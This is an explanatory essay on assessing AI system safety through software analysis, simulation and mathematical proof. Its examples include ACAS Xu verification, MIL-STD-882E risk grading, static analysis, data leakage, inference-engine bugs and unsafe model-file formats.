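# Software analysis, simulation and mathematical proof as ways to assess the safety of AI systems

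## What the three families are and what it means to compare them

Safety assessment of an AI system means finding out what harm the system could do in use, how likely that harm is, and whether the people responsible should accept it. Engineers had three broad ways to assess ordinary software long before machine learning. They could examine the software itself, run the system in an artificial environment and watch what happened, or prove something about it mathematically. All three are harder when part of the system has learned its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

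The comparison of software analysis, simulation environments and mathematical determinations comes from *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022). Two computer scientists at the Naval Postgraduate School wrote this technical report for naval aviation, with sponsorship from the Naval Air Warfare Development Center. In the abstract, they set out to evaluate which of these techniques are most likely to be "employable, usable, and correct".

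The report does not answer that question. The three adjectives appear only in the abstract and the extended abstract, and the forty-two pages that follow neither define them nor rank the three families. Kroll and Berzins wrote a survey. They sort AI systems by how people design them, and they sort the kinds of argument that might convince a sceptical expert that a system is safe. They then work through known hazards (unrepresentative data, a changing world, tampering, and operators who trust the machine too much or too little) and their remedies. The report has a section on formal verification, meaning mathematical proof about software, but mentions simulation only a few times in passing.

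The project's method explains some of this. According to its executive summary, *Weapon Systems Safety When Deploying AI Technology* (Berzins, 2021), the team searched the literature, discussed it in a seminar of students and faculty, and had students explore case studies of possible remedies. Nobody ran competing techniques on the same system. A project poster by Berzins, Barton and Kroll lists research questions about which factors designers must consider and what process would show how a design might cause an unwanted event, and neither question requires ranking the techniques.

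Kroll and Berzins conclude that methods for assessing AI components are immature, hard to apply, and effective mostly in special cases of "modest complexity", so they prefer to build safety into the whole system around the component. Berzins says more bluntly that the state of the art is "not sufficient for Navy needs". These are expert judgements based on the literature up to 2022, and they predate the language-model agents that many assessors now face. They give a reason to make the comparison but provide little of it.

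### Employable, usable, correct

Anyone comparing the three families has to supply the definitions. Those below are an interpretation, and Kroll and Berzins might have chosen others.

A technique is employable if an assessor can apply it to the system at hand at all, given the system's size and type and the access that its owner allows. Someone who can only send queries to a neural network cannot analyse its weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine what the network computes. (In a naval document the word may have a second sense. One sentence earlier the abstract speaks of "risk decisions on naval employment", so "employable" could mean something closer to "fit for a navy office to adopt".)

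Usability is whether the available staff can carry out the technique at acceptable cost and act on its results. The second part is easy to forget. Kroll and Berzins recall the Washington metro collision of 2009, in which a train struck another that had stopped on the track, killing nine people. Beforehand, an alarm had alerted dispatchers to a faulty track circuit there, where the control system would miss a stopped train. But dispatchers were getting about 8,000 such alarms a week, and they did not treat this one as unusual. Although that was an operating alarm and not a safety assessment, an assessor who hands a developer ten thousand unranked warnings about the code has created the same problem.

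Correctness is the hardest criterion to meet. A technique is correct if its findings are true of the system as deployed, not just of the system on the test bench. Several groups have built tools that predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in intensive-care patients. The tools won early praise, but Kroll and Berzins recount that they either lost their usefulness over time in the same hospital or worked badly in a different one. An evaluation done without mistakes at the first hospital could still be false of the second. Correctness here describes the finding and not the AI system, so a correct finding may be that the system is dangerous.

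There is no fixed rate for trading one of the three criteria against another. A method may meet one and fall short on another, as when a correct proof is barely usable because it takes specialists a year, or a simulator that anyone can run gives wrong results. Adding the criteria into one score would hide which of them failed, and an assessor needs to know that most.

### What changes when a component learns

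*Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) uses automated emergency braking as its running example. The system senses the road, assesses the situation and, if necessary, overrides the driver. Suppose one part of it applies a rule: brake if the gap ahead is shorter than the distance the car needs to stop. A programmer can write that rule and a colleague can check it. Another part has to decide whether a camera image contains a cyclist, and nobody knows how to write that as a rule about pixels. So developers make this part a learned component: they collect many images, label the ones with cyclists, and let a training procedure adjust a network's weights until its answers match the labels as closely as the procedure can make them.

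The difficulty starts with the specification, the statement of what a system must or must not do. Kroll and Berzins describe two traditional ways to write one. Developers can state which output belongs to each input, or they can state the rules by which the program must compute. Either method would work for the braking rule. For the cyclist detector, the developers have instead chosen a data set and a training objective, and the specification is whatever the two imply.

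This matters because methods for checking ordinary software need something to check against. No written requirement states whether the detector is right to ignore a cyclist who is carrying a ladder. There are only labelled pictures, which may not include any ladders. More pictures help, but the data set is finite and the variety of possible road scenes is unbounded. Rueß and Burton also point out that training is a heuristic search, so the network may give wrong answers even on the examples that were supposed to specify its behaviour.

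Learned systems also differ from ordinary software in how they can be repaired. When ordinary software fails on some input, a programmer can usually find and correct the faulty lines. Kroll and Berzins argue that the probabilistic nature of many learned systems rules out fixing individual failures this way, so assessors must look at aggregate performance. But an aggregate score can hide failures concentrated in a small group. Their example is a system that identifies aircraft parts and mostly sees parts from fixed-wing aircraft. If two parts in a hundred come from helicopters, a system that gets every helicopter part wrong and everything else right scores 98 per cent. Breaking the score down by group exposes the problem, but a person who understands aircraft must know beforehand which groups to check, because no algorithm supplies that knowledge.

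Certification has the same problem. Current regimes require a correct and complete specification before the system goes into operation. Partly for that reason, Rueß and Burton conclude that established standards such as DO-178C for aircraft software and ISO 26262 for road vehicles do not readily apply to AI systems. The old methods still apply as well as before to the braking rule and all the conventional code around the network, and Rueß and Burton recommend well-proven techniques for the deterministic parts of an autonomous system.

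### Verification, validation and the model gap

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification captures what people want in the world. A detector that finds every cyclist in a test set may pass verification. But if the test set shows only upright cyclists in daylight, and the car's owner drives at night, the detector fails validation. The terms are easy to confuse. The abstract of the 2022 report uses "validating" for checking software against a specification, where the body correctly uses "verifying".

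Rueß and Burton cite a similar division, Holloway's 2018 "overarching properties" of intent, correctness and acceptability. A system has intent if someone has properly captured what it is supposed to do, correctness if it does that under foreseeable operating conditions, and acceptability if it causes no unacceptable harm. Holloway's "correctness" describes the system, so it is close to what verification establishes and differs from the correctness of an assessor's finding.

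Validation is difficult because of what Kroll and Berzins call the model gap, the difference between the world and a system's representation of it. In their best example, a project set out to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit. One candidate model, which used readable rules, had learned that patients with asthma were at low risk. Doctors knew this was wrong, since asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. But the pattern did exist in the records, because the hospitals had a policy of admitting asthmatic patients at once, some straight to critical care, and the extra treatment improved their outcomes. The models did not account for this policy, so a hospital that followed their advice would have sent home the patients whom prompt treatment had been saving.

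Kroll and Berzins stress that no analysis of the model or the data alone could have revealed this gap. Finding it took people who knew how the hospitals worked. This should worry advocates of any of the three families. Software analysis would quickly find the asthma rule, but nothing in the software would show that it was false. A simulator that drew its patients from the same records would produce asthmatics who recover well. A proof that the model always rates asthmatics as low-risk would be valid even though the rule is false.

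Kroll and Berzins think it helps to know how people designed the system. In a data-driven design, the important choices concern data: what to measure, with which sensor, and how to draw the categories. In a model-driven design, they concern structure, as when engineers build a program for diagnosing engine faults from experts' fault trees. Kroll and Berzins find that data-driven systems are harder to verify, because the assessor has to assume a policy to verify against, but that steps towards validation are easier, because the assessor can question the measurements directly. Model-driven systems are easier to verify because their design choices are explicit, but harder to validate because those choices hide assumptions about the world, and closing a gap between the assumptions and the world means modifying the system.

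This argument is plausible, but the report gives no measurements to support it. It also seems to conflict with other passages. Two pages earlier, the report calls model-driven designs more amenable to the standard form of both verification and validation, and later it says that verification of AI systems has progressed more than validation, which it calls "poorly studied". The passages are consistent if "easier to validate" means only that a data-driven design gives an assessor more obvious questions to ask, not that anyone has a dependable way to answer them.

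The gap also changes over time, because a deployed model mostly stays fixed while the world does not. Kroll and Berzins therefore want every claim of validation to name the period for which it holds. Sometimes the system itself causes the change. If a program recommends certain engine repairs, technicians carry them out, their work enters the records, and the records then appear to confirm the program's recommendations. Berzins finds a related weakness in risk analysis. Almost all earlier work defines risk by the probability of an unwanted event and the severity of its consequences, and tacitly assumes that the probability stays constant. That assumption does not suit a navy, since hostile action is much more likely in war than in peace. The team found no version of risk analysis that allows for this. In line with these concerns, Kroll and Berzins see the best prospects for safe AI in controlled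 environments, where an assessor can list in advance most of what the system will meet.

### Where one family stops and the next begins

Software analysis examines a system's code, data handling, model files or network internals. For the braking system, it might reveal a routine that distorts images before they reach the network, or a training set with no night scenes. In simulation, the system acts in an artificial setting and someone computes or stages the consequences. A tester might run a thousand virtual approaches to a crossing and count the collisions. A mathematical determination derives its conclusion by proof or calculation from a model of the system and stated assumptions. It might establish that no change in brightness below a certain size will stop the network from detecting the cyclist in a given picture.

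These results answer different questions, and none of them shows that the car is safe. The first is a defect in a file, the second is a collision rate in a virtual town, and the third is a guarantee about one picture. Comparing the families means asking, for a particular claim about a particular system, which of them could test the claim and how we would find out if the test had gone wrong.

Some techniques sit on a border, and Kroll and Berzins draw no borders. A workable rule is to ask where one would look for the mistake if the result proved false. Take tests that an assessor designs by looking inside the network, choosing inputs so as to exercise parts of it that earlier tests left idle. They involve running the system, which makes them look like simulation. But nothing in them responds to the system's outputs, and if they mislead, the likely reason is that exercising the network's parts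 was a poor guide to finding its faults. They belong to software analysis. (The plain accuracy test on held-back data uses neither structure nor an environment. It is the baseline that all three families have to improve on, and according to Kroll and Berzins even careful versions of it give only an optimistic estimate of how a system will generalise.)

Sampling a system's behaviour in an environment counts as simulation, even when the result is a statistic with a margin of error. The artificial runs may not resemble real ones, and the arithmetic is rarely the weak point. Kroll and Berzins raise this worry about spotting periscopes at sea, where real sightings are too rare to train on and nobody can ensure that simulated ones follow the pattern of a future war. Fault injection also counts as simulation, because the emergency is staged even when the system is real. Chaos Monkey, a tool they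 mention, deliberately crashes machines in a large computing cloud to test whether the rest keep working.

Statistical certificates are the hardest to place. The assessor queries a network on many randomly altered copies of an input and then applies a theorem, which yields a statement such as "with 99.9 per cent confidence, no alteration smaller than this changes the answer". The evidence is a sample, as in simulation, but the theorem extends the conclusion to every alteration below the limit. Certificates therefore belong under mathematics, and the place to look for a mistake is in the theorem's assumptions. ISO/IEC (2023), in a standard on the robustness of neural networks, draw a sharper line. They accept that statistical analysis can demonstrate that a system maintains its performance under varying conditions, but hold that proving it requires formal analysis. That distinction is worth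 keeping within the mathematical family, because a certificate that holds with 99.9 per cent confidence leaves a small chance that the sample was misleading. An assessor who reports such a certificate should include its confidence level.

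## Stating the safety claim and choosing what can test it

An assessor cannot test whether a system is safe until someone has defined what counts as a failure and in which situations. To do this, the assessor names a harm, states a requirement on the whole system that would prevent it, identifies the property of the learned component that the requirement depends on, and specifies the operating conditions (the range of situations in which the claim must hold).

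### From a harm to a claim

Yu, Hulse and Irshad (2024), in *Understanding AI Risks in Transportation*, define a harm as damage or injury that has actually happened, and a hazard as a condition that could lead to one. An automated car's failure to detect a pedestrian is a hazard, and a resulting crash is a harm. They also separate the AI component from the system around it, which includes sensors and actuators, because whether harm occurs depends on the whole system. A second sensor may detect a pedestrian the AI component missed, or the brakes may respond too late even though the component detected her.

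ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is a good case for following the chain because it is small and heavily studied. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) describes how engineers first computed a very large table of the best advisory for each situation. The table took up too much room, so researchers trained a set of neural networks, which belong to an early prototype, to reproduce it in about a thousandth of the space. Once a second, the system takes in seven facts about its own aircraft (the "ownship") and one other aircraft nearby (the "intruder").

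| Input | Values covered |
|---|---|
| Distance between the aircraft | 0 to 60,760 ft |
| Direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | full circle |
| Heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | full circle |
| Speed of the ownship | 100 to 1,200 ft/s |
| Speed of the intruder | 0 to 1,200 ft/s |
| Time until loss of vertical separation | nine values from 0 to 100 s |
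| Previous advisory | five values |

The last two inputs, the previous advisory and a time value, select one of 45 networks (five advisories times nine time values). Each network has six layers of 50 units. The selected network takes the other five inputs and returns one of five advisories: clear of conflict (do nothing), weak left or weak right (turn at 1.5 degrees per second), and strong left or strong right (turn at 3 degrees per second).

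The harm is that people die when aircraft collide. Bak and Tran's system-level requirement uses a wider margin than physical contact, counting a near mid-air collision whenever the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and the time to loss of vertical separation is zero. The requirement is that no encounter that begins beyond 60,760 feet, where the system is inactive, ever reaches that state. One property of the learned component that seems to serve this requirement is that the networks command a turn whenever the intruder is straight ahead and approaching.

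The last step loses information because the property about turning is an open-loop claim, which judges single outputs of the network, while the requirement is a closed-loop claim, which follows the aircraft and the network as they affect each other over time. Bak and Tran point out that a network can satisfy open-loop properties without the system being safe, since the outcome also depends on how the aircraft responds to the turn and on whether the advisory changes a second later. An assessor who breaks a requirement down into properties of the component therefore also needs to argue that those properties are enough to meet the requirement. The assessor should also list causes of failure outside the network, such as a faulty sensor or a slow pilot, because no claim about the network will cover them.

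### How MIL-STD-882E grades the risk

Some hazards deserve much more work than others. The US Department of Defense grades them under *MIL-STD-882E*, its system safety standard from May 2012, which sorts harmful events, or "mishaps", by severity and probability. A catastrophic mishap could cause death, permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. A critical one could cause permanent partial disability, put three or more people in hospital, or cost at least $1 million. A marginal one could cause someone to miss working days or cost at least $100,000, and a negligible one falls below that.

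Probability runs from frequent to improbable, which usually means less than one in a million. A table then gives the risk level:

| | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

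Under the standard, a fatal mid-air collision is catastrophic, so its risk stays at Medium or higher unless the designers eliminate the hazard. Training and warnings do not count as elimination.

A hazard probability has no meaning without an exposure period, which could be an hour, an event or a service life, according to a supplement for an Air Force test complex (Department of the Air Force, 2026). Suppose an aircraft has a one-in-a-million chance of a mishap in each flight hour and flies 20,000 hours before it retires. Its lifetime chance of a mishap is about 2 per cent. A fleet of 500 such aircraft would have about ten mishaps on average, so at least one is close to certain.

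For software, *MIL-STD-882E* replaces probability with a software control category, on the grounds that historical data cannot give the failure probability of a single software function. The assessor assigns a category from 1 to 5 according to how much autonomy and authority the function has and whether anything else would catch its errors. Category 1 software controls dangerous equipment with no chance for anyone to intervene, and category 5 software has no effect on safety. Severity and control category together set the level of rigour, which is how deep and broad the analysis and checking must be.

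If the aircraft carries out the turns on its own, ACAS Xu probably belongs in category 1. If a remote pilot has to act on each advisory at once, category 2 fits better. Because the mishap is catastrophic, both lead to the strictest level, which includes analysis of the code. That analysis is less useful for a neural network. The code of an ACAS Xu network multiplies, adds and replaces negative numbers with zero, and an engineer could read it in minutes. Whether the network turns the aircraft left or right depends on its weights, which a review of the code would not cover.

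A human supervisor does not reduce the risk very much either. The Department of the Air Force puts the probability of human error in safety-critical work between 0.001 and 0.1. If a main safeguard depends on a person, assessors at the test complex therefore may not rate the mishap as less likely than level C, which *MIL-STD-882E* calls "occasional".

The standard has changed little since 2012. The current edition is the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), which is *MIL-STD-882E* with Change 1 of 27 September 2023. In their conference briefing *MIL-STD-882E*, DeLuca and Vega (2024) explained that Change 1 dealt with harm to civilians and reported that a technical group had found 62 gaps in the standard. A joint working group could recommend revising the standard, cancelling it or adopting a civilian one instead. An 882F would follow only if the group recommended revision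 and a higher council agreed. The Air Force supplement of May 2026 is still based on 882E with Change 1. Military assessors therefore have a mature way to decide how much a hazard matters, but it includes no guidance written for machine learning.

### Three kinds of claim

Once the assessor knows what is at stake, the wording of the claim largely decides which family of techniques can support it.

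Some claims concern faults in the code. An assessor might claim that the routine which selects one of the 45 ACAS Xu networks never selects the wrong one, or that no other routine mixes up feet and metres. Software analysis can support such claims because the evidence is in the program text, but they don't establish whether the system's advisories are good. Each claim has to name the type of fault, and the assessor has to know whether the tool covered every path through the program or only reported the faults it happened to find, because finding no unit errors is much weaker than showing that there are none.

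Other claims concern a rate, for example that fewer than one encounter in 100,000 ends in a near mid-air collision. A rate depends on which encounters occur and how often, so the assessor needs a simulation that generates realistic encounters and plays each one out. The resulting rate holds only for traffic like the simulated traffic, which might be mostly light aircraft on steady courses.

A third kind of claim covers every input in a range. For example, the network commands a turn whenever the intruder is within a stated distance, straight ahead and approaching. Distance and speed vary continuously, so there are infinitely many such inputs and ordinary testing cannot cover them all. Establishing the claim requires a mathematical proof.

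Refuting a claim about a whole range of inputs is far easier than proving it. A single counterexample, meaning a specific input that violates the claim, is enough, and any of the three families of methods may find one. A simulator can therefore provide excellent evidence against a claim that it could never prove. But a counterexample does not show how often the failure would occur, since aircraft may meet that situation every week or never. A proof that covers the whole range shows that the failure rate is zero, as long as its assumptions hold. A million simulated encounters without a failure are not a proof, because the system may still fail in an encounter that the simulator did not generate.

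A network small enough to check by hand makes these differences easier to see. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and one output:

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

ReLU, the "rectified linear unit" used in many neural networks, including those of ACAS Xu, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. With x1 = 0.7 and x2 = 0.2, the first term is 0.5 and the second is ReLU(−0.5) = 0, so y = 0.5. The requirement is that y ≥ 0.001 for every permitted pair of inputs. Another program might, for example, divide by y and misbehave if y is too close to zero.

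As stated, this is a claim about every input in a range. Turning it into a claim about a rate ("y falls below 0.001 in fewer than one case in a thousand") would require knowing how often each pair of inputs occurs, which the formula does not specify. Another possible claim is that the program computes the formula without error, which could be true whether or not the requirement holds.

### Closed and open worlds

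To claim something about every input in a range, the assessor must be able to specify that range. Kroll and Berzins distinguish closed worlds, where the number and kinds of outputs a system may have to give are naturally limited, from open worlds, where nobody can set the limit in advance. A gate camera that checks faces against a list of authorised staff works in a closed world, while a camera that has to identify whoever walks past works in an open one. A classifier with ten categories must fail when it meets an eleventh kind of object, unless one category is "none of the above" and the method gives special support to that answer. Even then, it is hard to put a limit on how often the answer will be wrong.

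ACAS Xu, which has five advisories and a short table of inputs, is closed because people drew a boundary around it. The speed limits in the table, which Bak and Tran took from the ranges used in training, exclude an intruder at 1,500 feet per second. The seven inputs describe one intruder, so a claim about them does not cover an encounter with two. An assessor who accepts such a boundary also needs a claim about what happens when the aircraft crosses it. Beyond 60,760 feet the system always reports clear of conflict, which answers the question for distance, but the assessor needs an answer for every other limit too.

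The cyclist detector has no such table, so the claim can't cover every input and must be narrower, like the earlier guarantee about brightness changes in one picture.

General-purpose AI systems are even harder to assess. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts from the way engineers assess a power grid: they split it into generators, lines and breakers, look up how often each one fails, and combine the rates. The paper argues that this method does not carry over to AI, because modern neural networks do not split into parts with known failure rates, and because a capable system may find ways to fail that nobody anticipated. It proposes that assessors trace pathways from what a system can do to the harm that might follow, place likelihood and severity in broad bands, each perhaps a factor of ten wide, and write out their assumptions.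 This is a sensible way to rank hazards and expose weak reasoning, but the bands still rest heavily on judgement and are not measured rates.

### What access each family needs

Kroll and Berzins hold that experts must be able to see as much of a system's detail as they need to be convinced. How much they need depends on the claim.

Software analysis needs the most access to the system. An assessor needs the source code to claim anything about faults in the code. Examining the learned part as well also requires the model file with its weights, and preferably the training data. Someone outside the company that built the system will often have none of these.

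Simulation needs only query access, because the simulator just sends the system an input and receives its output. For a closed-loop test, the assessor must also be able to query the system repeatedly, at the right pace, and with any state the system keeps between steps, such as ACAS Xu's previous advisory. An assessor with only query access should also have the owner confirm which version is answering, since a result about last month's version may not hold for this month's.

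Proofs usually require the weights and exact structure of the network, because most verification tools analyse it layer by layer. For some systems, an assessor can avoid this requirement. Bak and Tran build on a method that rounds every input to one of a limited number of values before it reaches the network. An assessor can then run the network on every possible rounded input, and the complete set of runs is a proof. The method works for any size or type of network and requires only the ability to run it.

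This method has two drawbacks. First, the number of combinations grows very fast with the number of inputs. Five inputs with 100 values each require ten billion runs, which is feasible for a network as small as those in ACAS Xu, but a black-and-white image of just 10 by 10 pixels has about 10^30 possible values. Second, the proof holds only for a system that includes the rounding step, so it does not apply to the deployed aircraft unless the owner builds that step into it.

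## Checking the code and data around the model

The cyclist detector depends on a lot of ordinary software. Programs prepare and split the images, run the training, load the finished weights, turn the camera's picture into numbers, do the network's arithmetic on a particular chip and pass the result to the brakes. An assessor can check all of this software with methods older than machine learning.

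### Proving that a line of code cannot fail

Static analysis examines a program without running it. The simplest tools, called linters, search the source code for suspicious patterns. Stronger tools work out which values each variable could take in any possible run. They are based on abstract interpretation, a theory Cousot and Cousot introduced in the late 1970s. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) explains the theory at length.

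Suppose a braking program estimates how many seconds remain before the car reaches a cyclist 200 metres ahead:

```
speed   = read_speed()
closing = speed + 5
seconds = 200 / closing
```

The speed sensor returns values from 0 to 70 metres per second, and the programmer has added 5 in case the cyclist is riding towards the car. The analyser covers every possible run by working through the program once with the whole range of speeds, instead of trying them one by one. After the first line, `speed` is between 0 and 70. Adding 5 means `closing` is between 5 and 75. That range does not include zero, so the third line can never divide by zero, and `seconds` is between about 2.7 and 40.

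The result depends on the assumption about the sensor. If the sensor can also return values as low as −10 when the car rolls backwards, `closing` ranges from −5 to 75 and the analyser reports a possible division by zero. The alarm is genuine, because a speed of −5 would cause a division by zero.

Other alarms are false. Here is a program that computes a rate over a five-second window, with a clock that reads from 0 to 60:

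```
start = read_clock()
end   = start + 5
rate  = 100 / (end - start)
```

This program always divides by 5. But an analyser that stores only one range per variable records `start` as between 0 and 60 and `end` as between 5 and 65. It doesn't record that one was calculated from the other. From these ranges, the difference could be anything from −55 to 65. This includes zero, so the analyser warns of a division by zero that cannot happen.

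A sound analyser never certifies a program that can fail in the way it checks for. It therefore has to allow for every value it cannot rule out, including values that never occur, and this leads to false alarms. A more detailed analysis would record that `end` equals `start + 5` and remove this particular alarm, but it would need much more computation. No tool can remove every false alarm. Urban and Miné point to Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can correctly decide, for every other program, whether that program is correct. Toolmakers therefore have to give up full automation, the ability to handle every program, or a definite answer every time.

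Good engineering can still make false alarms rare. Astrée, an analyser for the C programs used in aircraft, combines more than 40 ways of representing possible values. According to Urban and Miné, it handles programs of a few million lines with very few false alarms. It establishes that the code will not divide by zero, read outside an array or make similar errors, but not that the braking formula is right.

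### Test coverage and what aviation requires

Most checking of code still relies on tests, and coverage measures show how much of the program those tests exercised. Statement coverage is the share of statements that ran at least once. Full statement coverage is easy to reach but proves little. Suppose the car should brake if there is a cyclist and the cyclist is either near or closing fast. A single test in which all three conditions hold runs every statement, but it would still pass if the programmer had written "and" instead of "or".

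Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is stricter. The tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Four tests are enough here:

| Test | Cyclist | Near | Closing fast | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether there is a cyclist, tests 1 and 3 only in nearness, and tests 3 and 4 only in closing speed. The outcome changes within each pair. Test 1 would also catch the mistaken "and". The number of tests needed grows slowly with the number of conditions. A decision with ten independent conditions needs as few as eleven tests, while trying every combination would take 1,024.

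The aviation standard DO-178C requires MC/DC for software whose failure could be catastrophic (level A). At level B, tests must make every decision come out both true and false at least once, and at level C statement coverage is enough. Engineers have to derive the tests from the written requirements, so a gap in coverage means either that a test is missing or that the code implements no requirement. Standards in other industries differ, and *Formal methods and software engineering for DL* (Hains, Jakobsson and Khmelevsky, 2019) reports a comparison of standards from six industries which found that some of the major differences were matters of principle. An assessor should therefore not apply a coverage figure from one industry to another.

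DO-178C and its supplement DO-333 also let developers use sound mathematical methods for part of this work. But Urban and Miné note that a result about the source code does not count for the machine code unless the developers have also certified the compiler, which translates one into the other. Some aircraft programmers therefore use CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source code specifies.

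These coverage rules are much less useful for neural networks. The only decision in the code of an ACAS Xu network is whether a number is negative. In almost any encounter, some of its 300 units will be negative and others positive. So one simulated encounter could satisfy the level A coverage rule for that code while testing only one piece of advice. In response, researchers have developed measures that count a network's units instead of its lines of code.

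### When test data leaks into training

A model's score on held-back data is reliable only if training never used that data. If training did use it, even indirectly, the score is too high. Engineers call this data leakage. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with 200 rows of random numbers and random labels, on which no model can do better than about 50 per cent. The program uses all the rows to pick the 25 columns that best match the labels, and only then sets some rows aside for testing. It reports an accuracy of 76 per cent.

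Yang and colleagues built a static analyser that traces how data flows through such programs. It distinguishes operations that process each row separately, such as filling a blank with a fixed value, from operations that combine rows, such as taking an average. It warns when a result that combines test and training rows reaches the training step. It also warns when the same rows appear in both sets, and when developers score several models on the same test data and have no untouched data left for a final check.

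The team ran it on 107,603 public notebooks, the interactive documents in which data scientists write much of their code, and it reported leakage in 29.6 per cent of them. Repeated use of the test data was the most common kind (18.5 per cent), followed by leakage through preparation steps (12.3 per cent) and overlapping rows (6.5 per cent). Even among notebooks described as tutorials, the figure was 16.2 per cent.

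These rates are probably too low. The researchers also checked 100 notebooks by hand and found leakage in 40. In the notebooks it could process, the tool was right in 40 of its 41 warnings but missed 19 of 59 real cases. Checking by hand is not reliable either, since the first round of labels was wrong for seven notebooks. The step that causes the leakage is often far from the training step, on average 293 lines away in cases of leakage through preparation.

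How much this matters is less clear. Public notebooks include a lot of coursework, and a company's training code may be better. When Yang and colleagues experimented with some of the affected notebooks, accuracy often barely changed. But they had heard of research teams at large technology companies that tested models on their own training data and got meaningless scores. A warning is a good reason to repeat the evaluation on fresh data, but it doesn't by itself show that the score was wrong.

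The absence of a warning is only weak evidence that there is no leakage. The tool cannot detect whether someone used the same test set in an earlier version of the notebook. It also misses leakage that depends on what the data mean, as when two photographs of one cyclist, taken a second apart, are split between the training and test sets. As a more dependable remedy, Yang and colleagues suggest that anyone who commissions a model should never give the developers the test data.

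### Faults in the software that runs the model

The inference engine is the software that loads a model's weights and computes its answers. If the engine is faulty, a good model gives bad answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how this happened to Claude, the company's language model, in August and early September 2025.

A routing error sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8 per cent of requests to the model Sonnet 4, but a routine change in how the company spread its traffic raised the share to 16 per cent in the worst hour. Separately, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to words that should almost never appear, so an English question might get an answer with Thai characters in the middle.

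The hardest fault to diagnose came from a compiler. To choose each next word, Claude computes a probability for every candidate and picks at random among the most likely ones. The compiler had converted some of these calculations from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers, so different parts of the program could get different results for which word was most likely, and that word was sometimes dropped from the list. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024, then removed it in August 2025 after rewriting the code in a way they believed fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper bug in a fast approximate routine for finding the most likely words, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations ran before or after the routine, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on.

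DO-178C's rule about compilers addresses this kind of failure, in which the source code is right but the machine code is wrong. Analyzing only the source code cannot find the fault. Comparing results across processors did help, because the same code gave correct results on ordinary processors.

Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and trial releases to small groups did not catch the problem. The company says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so the evaluations did not detect what users were noticing. The scores were also noisy, the symptoms differed between platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. User complaints prompted the investigation. Anthropic has since built evaluations that better separate working implementations from broken ones, and said it would run quality checks continuously on the live systems.

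If an assessor had tested Sonnet 4 in July, the results would have been accurate about the model. By the end of August, they would no longer have applied to every answer users received, even though nobody had retrained the model.

Faults of this kind are not limited to one company. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) covers five engines and finds that more than 35 per cent of bugs have symptoms other than a crash. *Ekka* (2026) examines 70 silent errors in the inference engines vLLM and SGLang. The most common symptom, at 43.8 per cent, was text that looked fine but scored worse on standard benchmarks. Both studies count only bugs that somebody noticed, so they cannot show how many remain.

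Thorough checks can still miss bugs. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug from spring 2026 in the company's programming tool. The software was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. Instead, it deleted reasoning on every later turn, so the model continued with less and less record of why it had chosen its steps. The change that introduced the bug had passed human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and automated verification. Anthropic later reran its automated reviewer on the change. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. Because this test covered only one bug, which the engineers already knew about, it is weak evidence of how many bugs such a reviewer would find in everyday use.

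### Model files and borrowed code

Many developers download a trained model instead of making one, and the file can be dangerous to open. Pickle, a common Python format, stores instructions for rebuilding an object. Those instructions can call other functions, so opening the file may run whatever code its author put there. Safer formats such as Safetensors store only data.

Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, examined 10,023 popular repositories created on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, in the year to June 2026. They found pickle-based models in 9.3 per cent of them. *PickleBall* (2025) reports that people who convert a model to a safer format often leave the old pickle file beside the new one, so the assessor has to check which file the system loads.

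Scanners inspect these files without opening them, but they often raise false alarms. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. All 21 recent files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" were in fact harmless. Fickling, which flags anything outside an approved list, flagged nearly every harmless model it could read. Scanners also miss things. Qin and colleagues tried three of them on files with a kind of packaging that machine-learning software will open, and none could scan any of those files. Their own scanner raised false alarms on 0.7 per cent of harmless models and missed none of 92 malicious ones, but they assembled the benchmark themselves.

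Developers seem to pay little attention to the warnings. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, found that public code in 5,040 repositories mentioned 3,757 of the 16,977 models that a security database had flagged. None of the recurring usage patterns they extracted included code that checked where a model came from. These figures do not show that thousands of applications are compromised, because a flag may be a false alarm, a mention does not prove that the program loads the model, and the most frequently mentioned model is one that Hugging Face made for testing.

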